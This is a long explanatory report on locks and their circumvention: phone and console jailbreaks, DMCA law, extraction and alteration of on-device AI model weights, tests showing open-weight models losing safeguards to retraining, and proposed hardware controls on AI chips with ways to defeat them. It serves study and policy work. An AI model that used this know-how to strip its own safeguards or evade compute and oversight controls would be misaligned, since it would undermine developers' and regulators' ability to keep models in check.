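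But people also had more to gain from jailbreaking. Until Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, it was the only way to install other companies' apps on an iPhone. Many Americans did it to use a network other than AT&T, then the only US carrier that sold the phone. Apple later added copy and paste, multitasking, a quick-settings panel, other companies' keyboards and home-screen widgets, most of which jailbreakers already had in some form.

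Android provides some evidence that stronger locks are only part of the explanation. Owners of many Android phones can turn the lock off without an exploit, yet DoveRunner found that only one in 400 Android phones was rooted. That is still about six times the rate for iPhones, so difficulty probably matters too. The comparison can't show whether owners leave easily rooted phones alone because they have little interest in rooting them or because they fear losing a banking app.

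European law has also weakened the case for jailbreaking. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Apple has had to allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024. Bada asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the EU has partly opened the iPhone. Apple still checks and signs every app, and owners still can't replace iOS or gain administrator rights. Owners in the EU no longer need a jailbreak to use another app store, but they still need one to change the system itself.

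An AI developer could reduce demand for breaking the lock in the same way, by letting owners choose a model's personality, connect their own tools or read its memory. But if the lock is meant to keep the model from helping with dangerous requests, the developer can't offer that help as a feature, so it can't reduce demand among the people it most wants to stop.

### The PlayStation 3 and Linux

In its 2010 talk, fail0verflow similarly argued that the people skilled enough to break a console mostly want to run their own software, and that pirates then reuse their work. The PlayStation 3 came with OtherOS, an official option to install Linux, so people with those skills had little reason to attack it.

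The dates partly support this. Sony left OtherOS out of the slimmer model it launched in September 2009 and removed it from older consoles with an update in April 2010. By the end of 2010, a company was selling a USB device that let owners play copied games, and fail0verflow had worked out Sony's signing keys.

George Hotz got past the PlayStation 3's hypervisor in January 2010, when owners of older models could still run Linux through the OtherOS feature, and he launched the attack from inside Linux. OtherOS therefore gave people less reason to attack the console but also gave attackers a way to begin. Sony cited security when it removed the feature.

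Pirates had other reasons to ignore the console at first. Its games came on Blu-ray discs, and in 2006 Blu-ray burners and blank discs were expensive. fail0verflow's members were also hobbyists who liked running Linux, so they may have overestimated how many attackers were like them.

Other consoles are consistent with the argument but don't prove it. The PlayStation 4, which had no Linux option, was hacked about a year sooner after launch than the PlayStation 3. The Xbox One, which had a developer mode, went unhacked for much longer than either, but it also had better hardware security. Letting owners run their own software probably delays hacking somewhat, as long as the maker keeps that software well separated from what the maker is protecting.

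### What American law forbids

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998) bans circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, and also bans making or supplying tools to do so. A law firm's guide, *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), stresses that circumvention is a separate question from copying. An owner who breaks a lock only to install a program they wrote can therefore violate section 1201 without infringing any copyright.

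Apple's lawsuit against Corellium over its virtual iPhones shows that fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, does not necessarily defeat a claim under section 1201. In December 2020 a federal judge ruled that Corellium's copying of iOS was fair use but let Apple's section 1201 claim continue. The companies settled the following year.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. An exemption has let owners jailbreak phones since 2010, for example to run apps Apple hasn't approved. The Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists the current exemptions, which also cover smart TVs, routers and voice assistants.

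Console owners have much less freedom. The list allows console jailbreaking only when needed to preserve old games, and a separate repair exemption lets owners get past the lock to replace a disc drive. The Copyright Office rejected broader requests in 2012 and 2015, largely because a console that runs homebrew can usually run copied games too.

These exemptions cover only the person who breaks the lock. The Librarian can't exempt anyone from the ban on supplying tools. So an American can legally jailbreak an iPhone with a program whose developer could, in theory, be sued for distributing it.

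### The refused exemption for AI research

In the 2024 round, researchers who test AI models for bias and harmful answers asked for their own exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office refused and explained its reasons in *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024).

The supporters' evidence concerned services such as ChatGPT, which run on the developer's own computers. A company can suspend a researcher's account or limit the number of requests, and an exemption from section 1201 would not prevent that. The Copyright Office also concluded that the researchers weren't circumventing anything in the legal sense. Opening a new account with a valid password doesn't bypass the password check, and a cleverly worded prompt goes through the same filters as any other. The Office said such prompts were not analogous to jailbreaking a phone.

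The refusal went against the advice of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. In *a partial win for ai red teaming from the copyright office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which also supported an exemption, welcomed the finding that common research methods do not violate section 1201.

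That finding doesn't protect researchers from other laws. HackerOne (2025), which connects companies with outside security testers, warned that researchers could still face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. The Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but it doesn't explicitly cover tests for harms such as bias.

Nobody has settled how section 1201 applies to a model on a device the researcher owns. The Copyright Office noted that the proposed exemption could cover phones and televisions, but its supporters had given no examples of research on them. The Office also discussed fine-tuning, or training a model further on new data, which can weaken the model's refusals. It said a claim that fine-tuning is circumvention would face "several challenges", partly because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident.

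On that reasoning, an owner who already has readable weights could probably retrain the model without violating section 1201. Decrypting locked weights looks riskier, because the statute's definition of circumvention includes decryption. But the ban protects only copyrighted works, and the Copyright Office said it was still unclear whether copyright covers generative AI models. A developer would have a stronger copyright claim to the ordinary software that loads and runs the model.

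The U.S. Copyright Office is now reviewing the next set of exemptions. In *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), it says it intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will examine afresh. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

The Copyright Office has also sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions, along with the disputed medical exemption, into ten classes. Supporters have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and the last replies are due on 22 March 2027. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) describes six of the classes. Two are about video games, and another would let owners jailbreak smart TVs to remove software that identifies what they watch. None of the six is about testing AI models.

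### Who ends up in court

Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011, days after he published the PlayStation 3's root key. Its claims included violations of section 1201 and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A federal court in California quickly ordered him to take the material down and hand over his equipment, and later let Sony seek records of who had visited his website.

The two sides settled that spring, so no court made a final ruling on whether publishing the key was illegal. Hotz admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages. He agreed never to circumvent the security of Sony's products again, and to pay $10,000 for each violation, up to $250,000. The settlement kept Hotz quiet about PlayStations, but other people had already copied the key.

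Gary Bowser's punishment was far harsher. Bowser, a Canadian, worked for Team Xecuter, a group that sold modchips and software for playing copied games on the Nintendo Switch and other consoles. Police arrested him in the Dominican Republic in 2020, and he pleaded guilty in the United States the next year to two charges over circumvention tools. In February 2022 a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also owed Nintendo $4.5 million from the criminal case and $10 million from a civil one.

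Prosecutors had charged two other men, one French and one Chinese, as leaders of the group. Neither had stood trial in the United States when Bowser was sentenced. Bowser had run the group's websites and dealt with its resellers rather than designing its products.

The law treats people who sell circumvention tools more severely than people who use them. Under section 1201, a copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device sold. A shop with 1,000 sales could therefore owe up to $2.5 million, while someone who modified a single console would owe at most $2,500 for that act. Criminal penalties, which go up to five years in prison for a first offence, apply only to wilful violations for commercial or financial gain.

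A maker is also unlikely to learn what an owner has done at home, and lawsuits against people who only modified their own device are almost unheard of. Nintendo can ban a modified console from its online service for far less than a lawsuit would cost.

An AI developer could expect much the same from the law. It could probably stop an American shop from selling phones or robots with an altered model, and make large websites remove the tools for altering one. That would keep the tools away from many casual users. Legal action would do little to stop an anonymous group abroad, or an owner who downloads the tool before the website removes it. A copyright claim is also unlikely to deter someone who wants an altered model to help with a serious crime.

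## AI models already running on hardware their users own

A console's lock controls what that console will run. Someone who copies a Switch game usually still needs a modified console to play it, so Nintendo's lock is still of some use after the game leaks. An AI model's weights, however, are a file, and a copy of it can run on hardware other than the phone it came from.

*Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) explains why such copies are easy to reuse. Unlike an ordinary program, which contains instructions for a particular processor, a model file contains only a description of the model's layers and the numbers in them. A separate program, the inference engine, does the calculations. Most developers use one of a few engines, most of which are open source. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can therefore run them on any computer with a suitable engine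 and enough memory.

This makes separate keys for each device, like those in the Xbox 360, much less useful. If a million phones hold the same model, decrypting one copy reveals the same weights as decrypting all of them, even if the developer encrypted each copy differently. Suppose each of the million owners has an independent one-in-a-million chance of extracting and publishing the weights. The probability that at least one owner does so is then 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%.

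### Models inside phone apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how well apps protected their models. Of 46,753 popular Android apps from American and Chinese app stores, 1,468 contained models, many of them for recognising faces or reading identity cards. In 602 of these apps, or 41%, the models were unencrypted, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app.

The other apps encrypted their models, but an app has to decrypt a model before using it, so the team searched the phone's memory for decrypted models with a deliberately simple tool. They tried 82 apps but could run the AI feature in only 29, partly because some of the others required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, which is 62%, though they report the success rate as 66%.

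That sample is too small, and too weighted towards popular models, to give a reliable rate for all apps. A more skilled attacker would probably have extracted more, though. The team even extracted models that one app had encrypted twice.

Many developers buy their models from the same few suppliers, so the models from those 18 apps turned up in 347 apps in all. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence to use its models offline, which gives a competitor a good reason to steal one. The team warned 12 companies. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models.

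Extraction has since become more automated. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a tool called DeMistify can extract models from apps by itself, and it successfully ran 82.73% of them.

### Hiding weights from the phone's own processor

A developer could try to decrypt the weights only inside the phone's trusted execution environment, which even a jailbroken operating system shouldn't be able to read. *TZ-LLM* (2025) proposes this for language models on phones. But *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that these environments have little memory and are far too slow to run a whole language model. The fast graphics processor is outside the trusted environment, where the owner can observe it.

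Several research groups have therefore tried disguising the weights. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying an input X by a table of weights W. The protected area can add a table of random numbers R to the weights, let the graphics processor do the multiplication with the disguised weights, and then subtract the effect of R:

X·(W + R) − X·R = X·W

If R is completely random, it hides W well. But the protected area then has to calculate X·R, which takes as long as calculating X·W, so the scheme saves no time. Designers have instead used disguises that need less computation, such as shuffling the columns of W, multiplying each column by a secret number, or adding a mask with a simple structure.

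Zhou and colleagues showed that these disguises share a weakness: they leave the direction of each column of numbers unchanged. For example, multiplying the column (3, 4) by 2 gives (6, 8), which is longer but points the same way. A company's private model is often a retrained version of a public one, so an attacker can compare the directions of the disguised columns with those in the public model. The team built close substitutes for models protected by several published schemes, including three presented at leading conferences in 2025.

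They also proposed a stronger disguise, which made the attacker's substitute on average no better than one made just by asking the model questions. But they tested it only against their own attack, which they did not adapt to the new defence, and only on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

### Tesla's driving computer

Tesla has protected its models much more thoroughly than most app developers have. In December 2023, three doctoral students from TU Berlin presented a voltage-glitching attack on the cars' Autopilot computer. The abstract of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat* (Chaos Computer Club, 2023), reports that they gained root access and could extract any code or user data. They also obtained the computer's unique key, which identifies it to Tesla's servers.

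The students spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought the circuit board from a scrap dealer, according to The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode*. They also confirmed that a hidden "Elon Mode" exists. They point out in their abstract that Tesla's protection kept competitors from the models but also kept outsiders from camera recordings that could help explain crashes.

The team later attacked the next version of the computer, Hardware 4. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, reports that Tesla sends the weights to the car encrypted, and that the computer decrypts them inside the secure memory of its AI processor and never moves them out of that memory. This is close to what the phone researchers were trying to achieve, and Tesla could do it because it designed a chip for the purpose.

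The glitch still worked, and the team found no new defences against it. On the one chip they measured, it succeeded in 292 of 60,083 tries, or about once in 206, whereas the Xbox One attack needed about 10,000 tries on average. At 33 tries a second, the Tesla glitch succeeded roughly every six seconds. Tesla had kept the decrypted weights out of attackers' reach, but according to the slides, an attacker can extract the key that encrypts them. The chip's root keys seemed to be safe. The team advises designers to keep keys in hardware slots wherever possible.

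Neither talk was about making a car drive with altered weights. That would be much more dangerous than copying the weights, and it would require a working car rather than a board from a scrapyard.

### The models Apple and Google supply

Apple's system software contains hundreds of small models for tasks such as filtering text messages and suggesting widgets. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files, many of them duplicates, from several versions of the software and judged that 368 had readable weights.

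The team also tested whether iOS would detect a change to a model. On a jailbroken virtual iPhone, they altered 16 bytes in a model that predicts how to present a user's interactions. The model's answer changed for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth. iOS loaded the altered file as usual. The only protection the team found was the signature on the system volume as a whole, which the jailbreak had let them bypass. Restarting the virtual phone restored the original model.

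The experiment suggests that someone who controls a running iPhone can alter a model without defeating Apple's checks on signed programs. The team argues that hashing each model file as the phone loads it would have caught all their edits with little overhead. That would help against someone who can change files but not the program that checks them. An attacker with full control of the kernel could probably switch off the check.

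Some models are also supposed to change. Eleven of the files were copies of three models that Apple had marked as trainable on the device. Nothing in the file distinguishes an approved training update from tampering, so the phone would have to sign each new version after training it.

Apple's large language model seems to be better protected. RSAC estimated that people owned at least 200 million devices that could run it by December 2025, and as far as its researchers could tell, neither users nor apps could read its weights. On Macs, Apple delivers AI components in cryptexes, which are sealed disk images that the system checks before using. The Eclectic Light Company's *Cryptexes, AI and Creedence Clearwater Revival* (2025) counted 23 extra cryptexes on a Mac with AI switched on, totaling 7.2 GB.

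Google's Gemini Nano runs in the Chrome browser as well as on phones. The software that runs it reaches hundreds of millions of devices, according to Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*. Chrome keeps the weights in an ordinary file of about 4 GB, according to PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason*. A user called wave-on-discord posted a copy of the weights on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the title *gemini nano extracted from chrome*. The page lists two models that people have made by retraining the copy.

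This probably took no exploit, because the owner of an ordinary computer can read the files on it. Google may not mind much, since Gemini Nano is a small model that it gives away with its browser. A leak matters more when the model is used for security. Guyomard and colleagues copied the nudity-detection model for Google Messages, which was unencrypted, from a Pixel 6 and used the copy to make images that fooled the model.

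### Filters, instructions and add-ons

Apple supplements its language model's training with other safeguards, including content filtering, according to its technical report, *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025). In July 2025 a developer called BlueFalconHD published decrypted copies of the filter files. Hacker News commenter trebligdivad linked to one that had many rules about death, as well as rules for capitalising Apple's brand names correctly. Another commenter noticed that the rules didn't seem to include "unalive", a word people use online to get around filters for "kill".

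Publishing the files showed people what the filter would miss, though it didn't change the filter on anybody's phone. People had also been able to read the instructions that Apple gives its models. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about AI, was amused that these included "Do not hallucinate", and expected people to trick the image safety filter easily.

On Android, Google puts safety checks before and after Gemini Nano, as a diagram in its *Gemini Nano* shows. These checks are part of the phone's software, not the weights, so someone who copies the weights to another computer can run them there without having to break the checks.

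Apple also lets app developers train adapters for its language model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the model behaves but leaves the original file unchanged, so a hash of that file would still match. A model developer who wants to freeze a model's behaviour therefore has to approve the adapters too, or allow none.

The owner can still choose a different model. An iPhone app can include its own model, and Apple's software will run it. Apple has little reason to forbid this, since its customers want apps with AI features. Tesla's system is more restrictive and starts only software that Tesla has signed, but someone with root access can get around that.

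### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models have no lock, and people who download them can retrain them to remove built-in restrictions.

Researchers have therefore tried to train models whose safeguards survive later changes to the weights. Such safeguards would also help developers of locked models, because a stolen copy would still have them. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of one model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. It used nine kinds of attack and tried 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. It counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general test by at most 10%, to exclude those that ruined the model.

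All 21 models lost their safeguards to at least one attack. After the worst attack, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite, developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps of retraining, but the best result in outside tests was several hundred steps.

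Those models had learned to refuse. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had better results with models that never learned the dangerous material. They removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as the other safeguards tested could withstand.

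The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two powerful graphics processors, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded attacker could do. The filtered models could use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. A different safeguard reduced that problem, but none of the defences withstood retraining combined with supplying the information in the prompt.

Newer work suggests that developers can slow relearning further. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, filtering it out and also actively suppressing it during training. A billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone did.

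It is less clear how well data filtering will work on much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering's advantage over unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, grew with model size. But larger models also needed less retraining to recover the knowledge, relative to the computing used to train them originally. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls it an open question whether results for language models apply to models trained on biological data.

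Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out documents about viruses, but a model needs no specialist knowledge to lie or flatter, so it is hard to see what to remove to prevent that. The developer has to get the filtering right before release, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

### Models that stay in the data centre

Users of hosted models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, send requests to the developer's computers and get back answers. They never hold the weights, so breaking into their own phone doesn't help them copy or alter the model. The developer can also monitor requests, filter answers, and replace a faulty model for everyone at once.

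The table compares how much control developers keep over the three things they would need to freeze.

| System | Weights | Choice of model | Surrounding software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's language model | RSAC found no way for users or apps to read them | Apps can use other models | A developer decrypted the filter files |
| Gemini Nano in Chrome | A user copied and reposted them | Owner decides | A copy runs without Google's software |
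| Tesla Hardware 4 | An attacker can extract the encryption key | Tesla decides, unless a glitch succeeds | Tesla decides, unless a glitch succeeds |
| Open-weight model | Public | Owner decides | Owner decides |
| Hosted model | Stay with the developer | Developer decides | Developer decides |

The last row covers only the developer's own service. A customer who dislikes a hosted model can switch to an open-weight one, and an app that uses a hosted model can add its own tools and instructions.

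Some hosted services also let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. Hossain and colleagues point out that customers can disguise harmful training examples to get past the provider's checks. The provider can still withdraw the resulting model when it notices, which the publisher of an open-weight model can't do.

Hosting a model on a server isn't practical for every use. A car, for example, can't wait for a distant server before it brakes. Sun and colleagues found 1,468 apps using local models and 1,341 using remote ones. Apps tended to use local models for tasks such as checking live video of a face, where a delay matters, and to send speech and text to a server. A local model also works without a connection and keeps the user's data on the device.

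Where hosting is practical, it can also make data filtering more useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train a model without dangerous biological knowledge, then let trusted scientists use it with a restricted library of documents that supply what is missing. But anyone who already has those documents can give them to a downloaded model.

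## Proposals to build locks into AI chips

Hosting a model on a server keeps it away from its users, but not from whoever holds the server. The holder might be a cloud company, a foreign government or someone who bought smuggled chips. Several research groups have therefore proposed building locks into accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models in data centres.

Most of these proposals aren't about freezing a model. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, is mainly about enforcing American limits on chip exports to China. Later proposals are also meant to help rival states check that they are all keeping to a treaty on AI. But the locks would use many of the same parts as a phone's, and some would let a chip run only an approved model.

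### What the chips would enforce

Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have a basic lock. They check the signature on their firmware and reject old versions, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). The report adds that someone with physical access to the chip could probably defeat these checks.

CNAS proposes adding a licence that expires. A security module in each accelerator would keep the chip from running unless it had current firmware and a valid licence, which the maker or a regulator would renew. The licence could run out after a set time or a set number of calculations. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) explains that the licence has to expire because the owner controls everything that reaches the chip and could block a signal telling it to stop.

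Licence expiry would also close a gap on AI chips that the locks on phones and consoles leave open. Rollback protection keeps older software off a phone, but the owner can keep using the current version indefinitely. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that each licence state the lowest firmware version it allows. An owner who refused an update would then lose the use of the chip when the old licence ran out. The licence could be delivered on a memory stick, so this would work in a data centre with no internet connection.

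Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update could add a basic version of this to existing accelerators. They also warn that a voltage glitch could defeat the signature check, as it can on game consoles.

To check where a chip is, a trusted server would send it a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that takes t seconds puts a limit on the distance d:

d ≤ 300,000 km/s × t ÷ 2

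If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can't seem nearer than it is. A reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds to reach a server in Singapore, about 3,800 km away. CNAS cites an estimate that a software-only version of this location check would cost less than $1 million to build.

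The timing proves only that something with the chip's key is nearby. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that someone with physical access may be able to extract the key, put it in a computer near the server and send the chip somewhere else. They propose recognising each chip by its own physical characteristics, which would be harder to transfer to another device than a key.

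Another proposal limits how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly, so CNAS suggests allowing fast connections only within a group of limited size. RAND, a research institute, had called this a "fixed set" in its 2024 report *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*. The limit would make it hard to train a new leading model on exported chips. It would do little to stop anyone from altering an existing model, because retraining takes far fewer chips. Retraining in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took only two.

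The proposal closest to freezing is controlled deployment, as Petrie and colleagues call it. The developer would encrypt a model's weights so that only certain chips could decrypt them, and those chips would run the model only with its safeguards in place. Authorities could also sign a particular model as permanently allowed, so that a chip could run it even after its licence had expired. Petrie and colleagues warn that this is risky because people may not discover what a model can do until long after its release. A permanent approval would then let a faulty model keep running, just as old signed apps kept running on the Android phones that Busch and colleagues tested.

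### One design from the processor to the inspector

Petrie and colleagues call their design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) required that nobody be able to bypass the lock, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without destroying the chip.

The design starts with a small secure processor, the guarantee processor, between the accelerator and the outside world. It monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can block them. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising part for an outside group to adapt for this. The card already handles the traffic between servers. They want the processor's design to be public so that states that distrust the manufacturer can check randomly chosen chips against it. Alternatively, three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and decide by majority vote.

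The guarantee processor would encrypt whatever leaves the protected area. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this takes about 75 operations per byte, and Nvidia's H100 accelerator can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Dividing one workload by the other gives the cost as a share of the chip's computing power:

| What the chip encrypts | Bytes per second | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|
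| Traffic to the wider network | 128 billion | About 0.5% |
| Traffic to nearby accelerators | 900 billion | About 3% |
| Traffic to its own memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |

Encryption is therefore much more affordable than Huang estimated it would have been on the first Xbox.

The guarantee processor also holds the rules, and accepts new ones only with valid signatures. On a phone, one company signs every update. FlexHEG could require signatures from k out of n parties, which might be governments. With five parties and k = 3, a thief would need three private keys to change the rules, and any three parties (in general, n − k + 1) could block a change by refusing to sign. If all five had to sign, a thief would need every key, but any one party could block a security fix.

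Next, the processor has to work out what the accelerator is doing. This is difficult because a large job is spread over many chips, and each one seems to be doing ordinary multiplication. Even counting the calculations that went into a model is difficult, because some can be counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A adds B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, but the two chips have done only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that every chip keep a separate count for each chip that contributed. When a chip receives another chip's list, it keeps the higher number for each entry, so A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. A list covering a million chips would take only about 30 megabytes.

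A developer could get around a limit on operations per training run by stopping at the limit and feeding the partly trained model back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne suggest making chips wait before they use data of unknown origin. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a wait of three months, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months.

Checking that a chip is running one approved model should be easier, since the processor could compare the hash of the model's weights with a signed hash. But an agent's tools and memory may be on other computers, where the processor can't check them. The processor also can't detect how people use the model's answers. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for security flaws, which does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

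These mechanisms all need protection from someone with a drill or a probe. A tamper-evident casing shows an inspector that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive casing might have a fine mesh of wires in its walls and sensors that detect when the mesh breaks. It would then automatically erase the chip's keys, and could also destroy the chip with a surge of voltage or a small charge of nanothermite, a fast-burning material.

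Banks and other organisations have long used such casings for small security processors, but an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or cooling liquid has to pass through the walls. One casing around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one for each chip, but somebody would have to open it whenever a part inside failed. Petrie and Aarne knew of only four products with the top rating in the American standard for these casings. They think states can probably get through even the best, though they can't estimate the cost per device.

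FlexHEG was originally supposed to enforce its rules without anyone knowing where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions will, in practice, need inspections, which require a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

Inspectors wouldn't have to open every casing. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and its operator has tampered with 100 of them. If inspectors examine 300 at random and always recognise tampering, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the operator has tampered with just one server containing eight chips, the chance falls to about 22%. Inspections could therefore work well against someone who wants to train on thousands of altered chips, but much less well against someone who needs only a few to copy a model.

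CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Replacing the chips already in use would take longer. Petrie and Aarne expected accelerators with built-in FlexHEG hardware to displace the others in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would meanwhile keep running with few or no guarantees.

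### The iPhone as a precedent

CNAS supports its case with locks that companies already use. Google checks remotely that the chips in its data centres are running the right software, and some computer games use a security chip in the player's PC to detect cheating. CNAS also says that the iPhone's hardware ensures that owners "can't" install unauthorised applications.

That claim is too strong, given how many iPhones people have jailbroken. CNAS's later paper praises a better example, the Secure Enclave, which has held up well, but credits it with keeping out unapproved operating systems and apps. On an iPhone, the boot ROM and the kernel mostly do that, and attackers have broken into both. The same paper cites the Clipper chip of the 1990s as a warning. The US National Security Agency promoted that chip as a way to secure communications, but gave the government a built-in way to read them.

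Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, compares the proposed locks with the copy protection on films and games, and doubts that they would match the Enclave's record. A state trying to evade export controls would put far more money into an attack than anyone has put into jailbreaking an iPhone. Rohlf argues that a lock is useful only if the attacker has to repeat expensive work on every chip. If all the chips share one software flaw, an attacker who finds it can unlock them all, and the maker may struggle to patch chips that its adversary holds.

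### A lock on graphics cards that miners removed

Nvidia has already sold chips that were meant to recognise and slow a particular workload. In February 2021, when miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers, it announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. The company said a secure exchange between the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) would stop anyone removing the limit.

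In March Nvidia released a test version of the driver that removed the limit on some set-ups, because the company had left in code meant for its own developers. It withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded copies. Nvidia had signed the driver, so nobody had to forge a signature.

Nvidia put the limiter on more cards that spring. Miners then recovered more and more of the lost speed by disguising or rearranging their calculations. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that it said restored all of it. Ethereum stopped using this kind of mining that September, so the limiter had worked, though less and less well, for most of the period when it mattered.

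A chip that accepts only signed AI models would have an advantage over Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to detect one kind of calculation on cards that ran everything else at full speed. The chip would only have to check each model's signature. But a rule against large training runs would have the same difficulty as the mining limiter, because the chip would again have to detect one kind of calculation. The developer's own mistakes could defeat either lock, since a signed test version with the checks switched off would unlock every chip that accepted it.

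### Cheap attacks on expensive servers

Cloud companies already sell a partial version of controlled deployment, called confidential computing. A trusted execution environment in the server's main processor keeps data encrypted in memory, and remote attestation lets the customer check what the server is running. Nvidia's accelerators also support this.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on servers with current Intel and AMD processors. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between the processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including ones that sign attestation reports. These keys let them make a job seem to be running under Nvidia's protection when it was not. A few weeks earlier, another team had shown that a device costing about $50 could defeat similar protections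 on servers with an older type of memory.

Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these products to withstand physical attacks, and CNAS had said much the same of commercial versions in 2024. The results show how little it can cost to defeat the protection on sale today, but they don't prove that a casing built to resist such attacks would fail. A customer who relies on today's protection still has to trust the company that owns the building not to tamper with the hardware.

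### How a data centre differs from a living room

In some ways, data centres should be easier to police than game consoles in people's homes. Nintendo can't visit millions of homes, but the largest AI systems are in a fairly small number of buildings that use enormous amounts of electricity. A console owner needs to modify only one machine, while someone who wants to train a leading model on altered chips has to alter thousands and keep the staff quiet.

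The operators also depend on the manufacturer, while an iPhone owner can do without Apple's help for years. Operators need replacement parts, new drivers and help when thousands of chips fail to work together, and Nvidia could refuse all of these to a customer whose chips failed a check.

Many operators would even want the lock. An AI developer that rents servers wants to keep its model's weights from the servers' owner, and Petrie and colleagues expect this demand to pay for much of the early work. Jailbreakers have never given phone makers that kind of support. But that support disappears when the lock enforces rules meant to restrain the developer.

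Inspection has a poor record so far against determined smugglers. CNAS describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, installed 2,400 AI chips in a data centre there to satisfy the inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Repeated location checks would have made this harder, provided the keys stayed in the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that honest owners could use such checks to show they still have their chips.

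The attackers are also much stronger. Microsoft designed the Xbox One's lock to stop people who wanted free games. A government can buy laboratory equipment that few of those people would pay for and practise on as many chips as it can get. It could also plant an employee at the manufacturer or steal the source code, as Rohlf expects states to try.

How much a lock protects depends heavily on what the attacker wants. Someone who needs the computing power of 10,000 locked chips has to unlock nearly all of them, so a lock that costs $20,000 per chip to break would add about $200 million to the cost. Someone who wants the model may need to unlock only one server. Breaking the locks on its eight chips would cost $160,000, which is very little to pay for a leading model, and the copied weights would then run on any accelerator that has no lock.

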